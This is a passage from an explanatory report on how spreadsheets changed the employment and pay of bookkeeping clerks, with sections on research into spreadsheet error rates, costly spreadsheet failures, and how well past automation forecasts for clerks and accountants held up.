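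Tasks and pay might also change together for some other reason, so Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Relative pay rose where they predicted a gain in expertise and fell where they predicted a loss. But across 300 occupations, a predicted gain in expertise had no detectable effect on the number of jobs. A clear negative effect appeared only when they excluded four occupations that had nearly collapsed, among them telephone operators and office machine operators.

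Their reason is that the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that only people can do, and these four don't fit that assumption. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a test of the model, but someone in 1980 trying to forecast employment would not have known which occupations to leave out.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson's main example compares bookkeeping clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers could take over much of the work in both jobs, so measures of exposure would predict much the same future for them. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation:

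| | Number, 1980 | Number, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980 bookkeeping clerks earned 9 percent less than inventory clerks, and by 2018 they earned 46 percent more. Autor and Thompson argue that computers took over the simpler recording work in bookkeeping and left clerks with the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that required the most knowledge, such as computing prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

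The change of category that probably inflated the number of inventory clerks may also have lowered their average pay, if the shelf stockers and order fillers it added earned less.

The bookkeeping clerks' raise is also less impressive when compared with what other women gained. Nine in ten clerks were women in 1980, and women's pay grew quickly over the following decades. This table converts Autor and Thompson's rounded rates of growth per decade into approximate changes from 1980 to 2018:

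| Group | Change in real hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | +39% |
| All workers | +26% |
| All women | +41% |
| Women with some college but no four-year degree | +21% |
| Women with only a high school diploma | +12% |
| All clerical and administrative workers | +16% |

Bookkeeping clerks' pay rose about as much as women's average pay. But that average rose partly because many more women had degrees by 2018, and women with a given level of schooling gained much less. Only about one in ten clerical workers had a degree in 1980, so women without degrees are probably the better comparison. Bookkeeping clerks did considerably better than those women, unless the clerks' own schooling improved unusually fast.

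### Too few qualified people or too little work

Autor and Thompson think the number of clerks fell because fewer people could do the harder job that remained. In a footnote, they accept that it is also plausible that clerks became so productive that they saturated the demand for their work. Their model excludes this possibility because they assume that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above 1.

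For bookkeeping, the explanation in the footnote is more convincing. The paint wholesaler doesn't sell more paint when posting a sale becomes cheaper. A growing shortage of qualified people is also hard to believe. Bookkeeping requires no formal qualification, and the share of American workers with a college degree rose by about 4 percentage points per decade, so a firm hiring clerks in 2018 could choose from a better-educated workforce than in 1980.

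Saturated demand would explain why there were fewer clerks, but not why they earned more. If firms need fewer clerks, a clerk of a given ability should, if anything, earn less. Average pay could still have risen because the remaining work was harder and firms paid for more capable people to do it, or because the clerks who remained had always been better paid.

### Who was left in the average

If an office has five clerks who earn $11 an hour and five who earn $15, the average wage is $13. When four of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises 10 percent, to $14.33, even though nobody gets a raise.

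*Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality* (Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran, 2022) found a similar pattern in the records of West German men in full-time jobs between 1985 and 2010. Men who left an occupation earned on average 16 percent less than those who stayed, and men who entered one earned 21 percent less than those already in it. Growth therefore holds down an occupation's average pay by bringing in many low earners, while decline pushes the average up because low earners leave and few new ones are hired.

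The clearest example is machine operators, whose number fell by half while their average pay rose by about 10 percent, the same as for IT experts, whose number nearly tripled. Böhm and colleagues found a difference in pay growth between growing and shrinking occupations only when they looked at individuals. Among men who stayed in the same occupation, pay grew about one percentage point a year faster in occupations that doubled in size than in those that stayed the same size.

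By one estimate, when an occupation doubles in size, the average skill of its workers falls by 12 percent. About two-fifths of this effect is due to age, since the people who enter or leave the occupation tend to be younger and have had less time to learn the job.

American clerks' share of all workers fell by 57 percent between 1980 and 2018. If the same relationship held for them, their average skill, and with it their pay, would have risen by roughly 15 percent relative to the average occupation. Their pay actually rose about 11 percent more than the average worker's, so the departure of lower-paid clerks could account for the entire gain. This calculation is rough because it applies an estimate for German men to American clerks, who were mostly women.

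Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two effects across their 303 occupations. Their results suggest that both the mix of workers and the pay of those who stayed changed, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

### Retirement, reduced hiring and layoffs

Thompson told MIT Sloan that companies can manage this kind of decline by not replacing workers who leave. The timing suggests that many older clerks never lost their jobs to software. A clerk who was 45 when VisiCalc went on sale turned 65 in 1999, when the household survey still showed only 14 percent fewer clerks than in the 1980s.

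People also often change occupations without being forced to. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedes who were 25 to 36 and employed in 1985. By 2013, when the oldest were 64, only 29 percent were still working in the same occupation. That is equivalent to about 4 percent leaving each year, though this estimate may be somewhat high because Sweden changed its occupational codes during that period.

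The number of American clerks fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1988 to 1999, and the number of full-time clerks fell by 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. If American clerks moved on as often as Swedish workers did, employers could, on average, have made these cuts by replacing only some of the people who left. The main exception is 2001 to 2003, when about one in seven full-time clerk jobs disappeared. Attrition of 4 percent a year would not have covered that loss, so some clerks very likely lost their jobs.

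Someone who left school in 2005 and would once have become a clerk had to find other work. A study that starts with existing clerks can't show whether that work was better or worse than clerking.

### What occupational decline cost Swedish workers

The Swedish study is the best available evidence on workers who were already in an occupation when it declined. Edin and colleagues used two editions of the US government's career handbook to find occupations in which US employment had fallen by more than 25 percent since the mid-1980s. They then matched these to the 1985 occupations of about 877,000 Swedes. They used American data to distinguish small declining occupations, such as typists, from larger ones, such as secretaries. About one in eight Swedish employees worked in an occupation that later declined.

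They compared these workers with others of the same sex, age, education, earnings and county. In a stricter version, they also compared people in similar occupations and industries. The smaller losses in the table come mostly from the stricter version:

| Loss between 1986 and 2013 | All workers in declining occupations | Lowest-paid third of each occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 2–5% | 8–11% |
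| Time in work | 2–6 months | 14–17 months |

Edin and colleagues conclude that most workers coped well. Still, the loss of 2 to 5 percent added up over 28 years to between one and about two times a worker's annual earnings at the start. The estimates probably overstate the loss that occupational decline caused, because workers in other occupations may have gained from the same new technology.

The lowest paid lost more, although a simple theory would predict the opposite. If people choose the job they do best, the best typists have the most to lose when typing jobs disappear, since they are unlikely to be equally good at anything else. Edin and colleagues think the least able typists lost more because they also found it hardest to get another job. Workers in the lowest-paid third spent about 63 more days unemployed than similar workers in other occupations. For all workers in declining occupations,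 unemployment accounted for roughly a third of the lost working time and government retraining for just under a tenth.

The losses also depended on age and sex. People who were 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about eight months of work in the simpler comparison, about half of it because they retired earlier. Those who were 49 to 60 lost less, probably because they retired before the decline had gone far. Women lost more working time than men but less in earnings. Since the study compares people with the same education, its main results don't show whether a degree reduced the losses.

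Annual losses were largest in the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s, which fits the timing of the American clerks' losses.

These results are averages for many declining occupations, including machine fitters and telephone operators, so bookkeepers may have done better or worse. The fall in the number of American clerks would only just have met the study's definition of decline. Sweden also has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining. However, an earlier version of the study found similarly modest average losses in American data, though with more uncertainty.

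### Whether clerks became accountants

We can't tell from job counts whether clerks moved up into the new accounting jobs. Between 1988 and 2000, employers reported 127,000 fewer clerk jobs and 126,000 more accountant jobs. These are net changes, so they would be the same if 127,000 clerks had retired and 126,000 new graduates had become accountants.

Clerks probably didn't become accountants in large numbers, because the job usually required a degree. If bookkeeping clerks were as likely to have a degree as other clerical workers in 1980, about 160,000 of them had one. The rest would usually have had to earn one first. The household survey shows 553,000 more accountants in 1999 than in 1983. Some clerks certainly studied at night and became accountants, and later clerks were more likely to have degrees already. Still, people who had never been clerks probably filled most of the new jobs,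 and some of the other new accountants in the survey may have been clerks who only got a better title.

Clerks who changed occupation may also have moved into many different kinds of work. In the Swedish study, only about 40 percent of all workers were still in the same broad group of occupations 28 years later, although the others include people who had stopped working. Autor and Thompson's model can't show where clerks went, because it gives each worker a fixed level of expertise, which rules out a clerk learning to be an accountant. The Swedish records could show this for Sweden, since they include many workers' occupations in both 1985 and 2013.

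## Spreadsheet errors: how common, how costly, how controlled

Most large business spreadsheets probably contain at least one wrong formula. Most of these mistakes hardly matter, but a few have contributed to losses of millions or billions of dollars. Nobody seems to have measured how often paper budgets were wrong, so there is no proof that spreadsheets made business figures less reliable overall.

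### From wrong sums to wrong formulas

Anyone who reworked the paint wholesaler's budget on columnar paper had sixty chances to get the arithmetic wrong. Spreadsheets eliminated arithmetic errors like the one Frankston made when he calculated a profit by hand in an article about his own program, but users can still enter the wrong formula.

Suppose the wholesaler starts paying $800 a month for insurance. A clerk inserts a row for it under rent, but the formula for net profit still subtracts only commission and rent. Each month's profit is now $800 too high, and the year's is $9,600 too high. Someone working down the column with a pencil would probably have noticed the new row. On the screen, all twelve profits are wrong by the same amount, so none stands out.

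The next year, a new sales manager copies the file, types in new sales figures and inherits the mistake. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts, and about half had encountered errors caused by reusing a spreadsheet. One large nonprofit used a faulty worksheet to calculate returns for several years, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. Yet some analysts were certain their old spreadsheets were right because they had used them so many times.

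The most common complaint, from 76 percent of the people interviewed, was inaccurate data. Some of it was mistyped. One health insurer had changed the units for pills in its database but not in a spreadsheet that used the data, so it paid too much in reimbursements. Some analysts had adjusted uncertain numbers until they got the answer they wanted, much as Levy described in 1984.

Spreadsheets may also have removed a useful check. Don Jackson, the Cincinnati accountant, used to have an employee verify every figure on a reworked sheet. Once the program did the arithmetic, there was less reason to pay someone to check the figures, although the formulas still needed checking.

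### Errors in experiments

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent decades collecting research on spreadsheet errors. In a typical experiment, participants build a spreadsheet to solve a written business problem. The researchers know the right answer, so they can find every mistake. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists experiments with about a thousand participants, most of them students. Fifty-one percent of their spreadsheets contained mistakes, even though most had only 25 to 50 cells.

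In one of these tasks, participants had to work out the cost of building two walls. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days on each wall, or 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labor. Panko and a colleague had made the task easy on purpose, but 35 percent of the undergraduates still made a mistake. They often left out the size of the crew, the number of days or the length of the day. In a group of only 17 business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience, 24 percent made a mistake, but the difference was not statistically significant.

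People also underestimate how likely they are to have made a mistake. In another experiment, half the students put that chance at 10 percent or less, but 86 percent of the class had made one. When Panko asked who thought they were among the 14 percent with no mistakes, well over half the class raised their hands.

The cell error rate is the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells that contain a mistake, though some experiments count other cells too. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports an average of 3.9 percent across 14 experiments with 967 people who worked alone. Professional programmers do only slightly better, with errors in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines in four large collections of inspected software. Panko attributes the errors to human fallibility rather than to spreadsheet programs.

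The comparison with programmers is persuasive, but a student solving an unfamiliar problem alone has less reason to be careful than someone preparing a budget for a boss. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) warns against applying laboratory error rates to spreadsheets in business use. Business spreadsheets are usually larger, which allows more mistakes, but people also use them repeatedly and may notice errors.

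### How small error rates add up

Let *p* be the chance that any one formula is wrong and *n* the number of formulas. The chance that a formula is right is 1 − *p*. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all the formulas are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 formulas, the chance that every formula is right is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one error. The table gives the chance for other values:

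| Cell error rate | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99% |

The number of formulas should include only those written separately. If the wholesaler's clerk enters a formula for February's sales and copies it across to December, all eleven cells are usually right or wrong together. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies the calculation to unique formulas and gets probabilities of 78 to 97 percent for the spreadsheets it covers.

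Business spreadsheets often have more than a hundred unique formulas. In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined 50 spreadsheets from companies, other organizations and the web. The median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, of which 105 or 193 were unique, depending on which program counted them.

Mistakes are not independent, because careless builders make more of them than careful ones do. They therefore cluster in some files, and for a given average error rate, the share of spreadsheets with at least one error is lower than the formula gives. The formula also gives every error the same weight, whether it is in the total profit or in a figure that nobody reads.

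### Errors in working spreadsheets

*How to review a spreadsheet*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, repeats the common statistic that as many as 90 percent of spreadsheets contain a mistake. That number probably comes from field audits, in which outsiders inspect spreadsheets that organizations use. Panko's latest compilation of such audits covers 85 spreadsheets, and auditors found errors in 94 percent of them.

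The share of spreadsheets found to have errors depends heavily on which audits one includes. Panko's compilation from 2000 covers 367 spreadsheets, and the audits found errors in only 24 percent. British tax inspectors audited 273 of them and counted only mistakes large enough to require more tax, which they found in 11 percent. Panko prefers the audits from 1997 onward because their methods were better. Those audits found errors in 91 percent of 54 spreadsheets.

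In their review, Powell and colleagues argue that even the later audits can't support a reliable estimate. Three of the seven sources behind one version of the 94 percent figure were unpublished, and most had little or no explanation of what counted as an error. The accompanying average cell error rate of 5.2 percent is even less reliable. Of the 43 spreadsheets behind it, 30 came from a consulting firm whose auditors had questions about 6.9 percent of the unique formulas in first drafts. Those questions didn't necessarily identify errors, and developers revised the models six times on average before finishing them.

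An audit can overstate or understate how common errors are, depending on which spreadsheets are chosen. A company may hire auditors because it already distrusts a file, or it may ask them to check an important one that its staff built with unusual care.

Powell and colleagues' own audits are better documented. For the study of 50 spreadsheets, they trained students and recent graduates to follow a fixed procedure with two auditing programs. The auditors found errors in 47 of the spreadsheets and in 1.79 percent of all formula cells. But they counted some numbers typed directly into formulas as errors, even though the results might be correct. Without that category, the share of formula cells with errors is about 1.0 percent.

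The auditors may also have missed some mistakes. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and could not ask the developers what they had meant to do.

A smaller audit fixed the second problem. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, asked five people at each of five organizations for a spreadsheet. Two researchers checked each one separately, then went through everything suspicious with its developer. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. They then corrected each error and recorded how much an important result changed:

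| Organization | Spreadsheets with errors, out of 5 | Errors | Errors that changed a result | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First large company | 4 | 17 | 8 | $110.5 million |
| Second large company | 4 | 23 | 17 | $74.0 million |
| First consulting firm | 5 | 7 | 4 | $4.9 million |
| College | 3 | 70 | 41 | $13.4 million |
| Second consulting firm | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets had errors, and 11 had an error that changed a result. Two files at the college contained 66 of the 117 errors. If the errors had fallen at random on 25 spreadsheets of equal size, we would expect nearly all of them to have at least one, but nine had none. So errors cluster, and the simple formula overstates how many spreadsheets contain errors.

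The research papers also contain copying mistakes. Powell and colleagues give the number of errors as 117 and, in the next sentence, as 177. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) repeats the wrong number.

### Why most errors do little harm

Of the 117 errors, 47 changed nothing, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the same number as the right one. Of the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage of a nonzero starting value, 47 changed the result by less than 10 percent and four changed it by more than 100 percent.

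Even the largest changes were not necessarily losses. The $110.5 million is how much one cell's value changed after the correction, and the audit did not trace whether anyone had acted on the old value. Many of the spreadsheets produced hundreds or thousands of results, some of which no longer interested anyone. Several developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but thought the answer was close enough.

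Powell and colleagues suggest that developers watch for mistakes in the results that matter and leave the rest, which would explain why so many of the surviving errors are trivial. Their sample may also have been better than average, since each volunteer chose a recent spreadsheet they understood well. A file that three people have modified since its author left the company would probably be worse.

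The person making a decision may also catch a wrong figure or give it little weight. Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 people and classified the responses of 44. Twenty-five thought spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions, ten used spreadsheets for decisions but were not especially worried, and nine did not use them very directly for decisions. One financial executive said that quantitative analysis was only the first 75 percent of a decision, and that a manager with experience of the business would notice a wildly wrong number or give other considerations more weight.

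Such confidence is hard to test, because managers can't report bad decisions caused by errors nobody found. The interviewers also recruited people mainly through personal contacts. But according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on what the accounting law of that name means for spreadsheets, two professional auditors each estimated to Panko that about 5 percent of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. If they are right, a company with thousands of spreadsheets would have many with serious errors, even though any one file is unlikely to contain one.

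### Five costly failures

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, an association of researchers and practitioners, keeps a list of dozens of news stories about spreadsheet errors. The list shows what can go wrong but not how often it does, because small errors and those that companies don't disclose rarely make the news. In most large cases, the spreadsheet was only one of several causes.

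A spreadsheet was most clearly to blame at TransAlta, a Canadian power company. TransAlta (2003) announced a pre-tax loss of US$24 million from an erroneous bid for contracts that hedge the cost of transmitting electricity in New York. The spreadsheet contained mismatched bids, which the chief executive attributed to a cut-and-paste error. Someone could have prevented the loss by comparing the final list with the intended bids before sending it. In an auction, a mistake costs money as soon as the seller accepts the bid, so an experienced manager has no chance to question the result later.

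In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The spreadsheet was much less at fault in this case, but Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's own investigation partly blamed a wrong formula in the one used to estimate Value at Risk, a measure of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days.

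The formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the right answer was 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out half as large as it should have, and the portfolio looked less risky than it was.

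But the loss came from the derivatives the traders bought, not directly from the formula. The bank's investigation also found that the office's risk committee met infrequently, that its chief risk officer was new to the job and that some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. A correct estimate might have led the bank to reduce the position sooner, but no one can say how much of the $6 billion that would have saved.

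The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made the most famous spreadsheet error in research. In 2010 they reported that the economies of rich countries with public debt above 90 percent of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1 percent a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the work to argue for budget cuts. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts obtained the spreadsheet and calculated that these economies had grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year.

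A formula for the average stopped five rows too early and left out five countries, from Australia to Denmark. This error accounted for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points. Most of the difference came from Reinhart and Rogoff's decisions about the data. They left out some years for three countries and gave each country the same weight, however long its debt had been high. One bad year in New Zealand therefore counted as much as nineteen years in Britain. Even in the corrected figures, heavily indebted countries grew more slowly than others, though high debt may be a result of slow growth as well as a cause of it.

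Public Health England, a government agency, left 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests out of the daily figures between September 25 and October 2, 2020. No formula was wrong. The agency said some files had exceeded a maximum size, and the BBC traced the limit to an old Excel format that holds only about 65,000 rows. Each test took up several rows. The people who had tested positive still got their results, but contact tracers did not receive the cases in time to warn others.

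The spreadsheet's limit caused the immediate failure, but the agency had chosen to pass records between its systems in an outdated file format. It could have caught the problem by comparing the number of records sent with the number received, the kind of check bookkeeping clerks had done for generations. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later found that infections and deaths rose more in the parts of England where more cases had gone missing.

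Spreadsheet users can also disclose data by accident, because a file may contain much more than the screen shows. Someone who copied a table from a paper file could see everything on the page. In August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a public request for staff numbers with a spreadsheet that still contained a hidden worksheet. It listed the surnames, initials and roles of all 9,483 officers and staff, some of whom had kept their jobs secret for fear of attack. The UK's data protection regulator fined the force £750,000.

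### Finding errors by review

The most common check for spreadsheet errors, looking at the final figures to see whether they seem reasonable, is also the weakest. Of the 45 people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed, 43 used it. One analyst found an error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board. A formula had pointed to a blank cell, leaving out a large part of the analysis, and the result had already passed many of these quick checks.

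About three-quarters of the people interviewed said someone other than the developer reviewed their spreadsheets. To measure how well reviewers do, researchers plant errors in a spreadsheet and ask people to find them. Panko reports that participants in nine such experiments found 60 percent of the errors on average.

In one of the experiments, knowledge of accounting helped people find errors, while experience with spreadsheets only made them faster. In a second experiment by the same research group, people who could see the formulas found no more errors than people who saw only the numbers. This suggests many reviewers don't read formulas carefully even when they have them.

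A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors lowers an error rate of 1 percent of formulas to 0.4 percent. In a spreadsheet with 100 formulas, the chance that at least one error remains falls from 63 to 33 percent. A second reviewer who catches 60 percent of the remaining errors would lower it to about 15 percent.

Reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In one study that planted 14 errors, fewer than 10 percent of experienced developers found each of the three hardest. If 10 percent of reviewers can spot an error, three independent reviewers together have only a 27 percent chance of finding it. Omissions are especially hard to find because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there.

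Groups still find more errors than individuals. In one experiment, people working alone found about a third of the errors and groups found about two-thirds. But in another, groups mostly just combined the errors their members had already found individually. If so, a company could get much the same result by having several people review the file separately.

The strictest method of checking spreadsheets comes from software companies, where teams go through a program line by line. Panko estimates that such teams catch about 80 percent of errors and calls this the only approach that experiments have shown to be fairly effective. It is also slow and tiring, and few companies would pay for it when a manager needs a budget the same day.

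At least eight people told Caulkins and colleagues that spreadsheets could get less checking when the stakes were high. An executive might build a one-off analysis alone, a file might be too confidential to show to many colleagues, or a big decision might leave no time for checking.

### Locking, testing and regulation

Locking formula cells takes little effort and stops users from typing numbers over formulas. If a number replaces a formula, this year's result may be right, but next year's will still contain the old number. A survey at an Australian mining company found overwritten formulas in about 30 percent of its spreadsheets. Locking also preserves any formula that was wrong to begin with. Only 20 percent of the people whom Caulkins and colleagues interviewed mentioned using it.

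Testing a spreadsheet with numbers whose correct result is already known can reveal wrong formulas. Only 13 percent of the interview subjects did this. In the audit of 25 spreadsheets, most developers had done no formal testing and usually blamed lack of time.

Auditing programs search for suspicious patterns, such as a formula that refers to a blank cell. In Powell and colleagues' study of 50 spreadsheets, 90 percent of the warnings from one program's automatic tests were false alarms, and the tests missed 64 percent of the error cells that the auditors eventually found. The program's map of each worksheet, which showed where a formula broke the pattern of its neighbors, was more useful and led auditors to 44 percent of the separate mistakes.

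Better planning also seems to help. In one experiment, students given no advice averaged 6.4 errors, while those advised on planning, simpler formulas or testing averaged between 4.2 and 4.6, about 30 percent fewer. But in an unpublished study, Panko found that keeping all assumptions in a separate section, as guides often recommend, made almost no difference to error rates.

In the audit of 25 spreadsheets, all five files from the second consulting firm were free of detectable errors, which shows that good work is possible. Powell and colleagues called them "works of art" and credited highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* suggests that the firm may have followed a rigorous software development process. Neither explanation has much evidence, and five volunteered files are a small sample.

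The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on internal controls made spreadsheet checks a legal matter for many public companies. Companies responded by listing their important spreadsheets, restricting who could change them, recording changes and requiring a second person's approval. These steps make it harder to tamper with a file, but only the second person has much chance of finding a formula that was wrong from the start.

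No study appears to have compared spreadsheet error rates before and after the law. The audit of 25 spreadsheets took place a few years after the law took effect, and eight of the ten files from the two large companies still had errors. Some of the files calculated tax liabilities in the billions of dollars and were "astonishingly complex". Powell and colleagues do not say whether the law applied to these companies, so the audit is weak evidence that the law failed and no evidence that it worked.

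Another option is to stop using a spreadsheet once the work becomes important. Davies, in *Snobby About Excel*, describes an informal rule among serious professionals. They could experiment in Excel for their own use, but somebody had to rebuild, check and take responsibility for anything to be made public. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the speed and independence that first attracted managers to VisiCalc.

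### The missing paper baseline

None of the field audits or experiments measured how often people made mistakes when they calculated by hand, so none can show that spreadsheets increased errors. The closest is a Finnish experiment from 1988, in which students made errors in 55 percent of the spreadsheets they wrote on paper and 48 percent of those they built on a computer. But the researcher measured errors in formula cells, so the students using paper were apparently writing formulas, not doing the sums by hand.

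Research on other kinds of human error suggests that paper was no safer. According to Panko, people get simple but nontrivial steps wrong 1 to 5 percent of the time, whether they are calculating or writing formulas. If the rate is 1 percent for both, someone reworking sixty figures in the wholesaler's budget by hand has a 45 percent chance of making at least one mistake each time the sales manager changes the growth rate. In a spreadsheet, the same budget needs only about six unique formulas, so the person who first builds it has a 6 percent chance of making a mistake in them.

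That comparison leaves out how paper tables were checked. Accountants added up each table both across and down to see whether the totals matched, and employees like Jackson's went over the figures again, so many slips never reached the client. A slip on paper also affected only one version of a budget, while a wrong formula can stay in a spreadsheet for years.

The number of calculations has also grown enormously. In the files that investigators obtained after Enron collapsed, researchers later found 9,120 spreadsheets containing more than 20 million formula cells in total. No staff of clerks could have calculated so many figures by hand. Businesses may well make far more mistakes in total than they did in 1978, even if each figure is more likely to be right.

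Researchers could still test part of this by recalculating old paper budgets in a spreadsheet and counting the wrong figures. Some company archives presumably contain budgets on columnar paper from the 1960s and 1970s.

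## How earlier forecasts for clerks and accountants turned out

Forecasts for bookkeeping clerks have been both too high and too low. In the early 1980s the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth that did not happen, while the most pessimistic researchers seem to have expected a steep decline almost two decades too soon. There are fewer predictions to check for accountants, because the best-known estimate rated how easily computers could do the job and did not predict how many jobs would disappear.

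### Forecasts from the early 1980s

The Bureau projected that employers would have 1,892,500 bookkeepers and accounting clerks in 1995, up from 1,613,500 in 1982. That is a rise of 17 percent, compared with 28 percent for all jobs. Hunt and Hunt worked out where the extra jobs were supposed to come from:

| Source of change, 1982–1995 | Clerk jobs |
|---|---|
| Growth at the same rate as all jobs | +453,000 |
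| Faster growth in industries that employ many clerks | +47,000 |
| Fewer clerks relative to other staff in each industry | −220,000 |
| Total | +279,000 |

The loss of 220,000 jobs was the Bureau's allowance for office automation and any other change that would let an industry manage with fewer clerks. That allowance was probably far too small. In the household survey, the number of clerks was the same in 1988 as in 1983. If it then fell steadily until 1999, it was about 9 percent lower in 1995 than in 1983. Total employment grew by roughly a quarter, close to what the Bureau expected, so the error was mainly in the forecast for clerks. To produce a 9 percent fall, the loss in the third row would have to be about three times as large.

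Employers' reports are not a proper test of the projection, because the Bureau's later figures include self-employed clerks, unlike its 1982 figure. But the reports also show a fall after 1988.

The Bureau was deliberately cautious. According to Hunt and Hunt, it changed an occupation's share of an industry's jobs only when it had substantial evidence, perhaps because earlier technologies had changed the mix of occupations less than most experts predicted. It did not publish the reasons for its adjustments, so outsiders could not check them.

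In their 1984 model, Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University assumed that computers would be the only source of higher productivity, which led to some strange results. For example, the projected number of farmers rose by 46 percent between 1982 and 1995, because the model left out all other improvements in farming. They also assumed that word processors would save typists 80 percent of their time. That figure matches a trade magazine's claim, but another source they cited put the saving at 20 percent.

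Leontief and Duchin projected 1.4 percent fewer clerical workers in 1995 than in 1982, and 34 percent more jobs in the whole economy. They had no separate projection for bookkeepers, but they projected 1.7 percent growth for the catch-all clerical group that included bookkeepers. This was closer to what happened to bookkeeping clerks than the Bureau's projection of 17 percent, but probably by luck, since the group contained almost ten million people in very different jobs.

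The most pessimistic forecast that Hunt and Hunt reviewed came from David Roessner and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who studied banking and insurance up to 2000. They expected voice recognition and artificial intelligence to spread through offices in the 1990s. They estimated that by 2000 bookkeeping clerks would do the same work in only 42 percent of the time it had taken in 1980.

For all clerical staff in banking, Roessner's team expected the workload to grow by 82 percent and the time per unit of work to fall by 59 percent. Employment would then go from 1.1 million to

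1.1 million × 1.82 × 0.41 = about 820,000.

The same method projected that the number of clerical workers in insurance would fall from 924,000 to 568,000. Together, the figures imply a loss of about 35 percent of bookkeeping clerks in the two industries.

The result depends on demand as much as on technology. If the workload in banking had grown to 2.4 times its 1980 level instead of 1.8 times, no jobs would have been lost. Roessner extended the past trend in a straight line. Hunt and Hunt objected that such large savings would make financial services cheaper, so customers would buy more of them. Their objection is good for banking as a whole but weaker for bookkeeping, because cheaper recording doesn't create more sales to record.

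There is no good count of bookkeeping clerks in banking and insurance in 2000 to compare with the forecast. According to the household survey, the whole economy had 14 percent fewer clerks in 1999 than in 1983. Clerks' share of all workers did not fall to 43 percent of its 1980 level until 2018. If the amount of recording per American worker stayed about the same, which is a big assumption, Roessner's team was nearly right about the size of the saving but expected it 18 years too soon.

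Hunt and Hunt rejected the pessimists' view. In 1986 they called an absolute decline in clerical jobs "extremely unlikely" for the foreseeable future, and thought it foolish to base policy on the possibility. They expected routine back-office jobs to grow much more slowly than average but not necessarily to disappear. Even slow growth was too optimistic for bookkeeping clerks, whose number probably peaked within a few years. Hunt and Hunt had already noticed that the number of bookkeepers had stagnated since the late 1970s, and thought accounting programs on microcomputers were a plausible reason.

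### What Frey and Osborne's scores mean

The best-known estimate of the following decades is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. The paper scored 702 occupations from 0 to 1 on how susceptible they were to computerization. Bookkeeping clerks got 0.98 and accountants 0.94. Frey and Osborne classed anything above 0.7 as high risk, and found that 47 percent of American workers were in such jobs.

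To score how automatable each job was, Frey and Osborne first labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, with help from other machine learning researchers. They then took official descriptions of how much each job depended on three things computers were bad at: handling objects in messy surroundings, being creative and dealing with people. A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier learned how these descriptions related to the labels and applied the pattern to all 702 occupations. Jobs with descriptions similar to those labeled automatable got scores near 1.

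Frey and Osborne tested the method by training the program on half of the labeled jobs and predicting the labels of the other half. In slides on the study, Osborne reports high accuracy over 100 random splits. But this test shows only that the program could reproduce the researchers' judgments, which might be wrong. Some of the program's estimates also contradicted those judgments in odd ways. It gave waiters a 0.94 probability of automation, the same as accountants, although the researchers had labeled waiters as not automatable. Judicial law clerks, whom they had labeled automatable, got 0.41.

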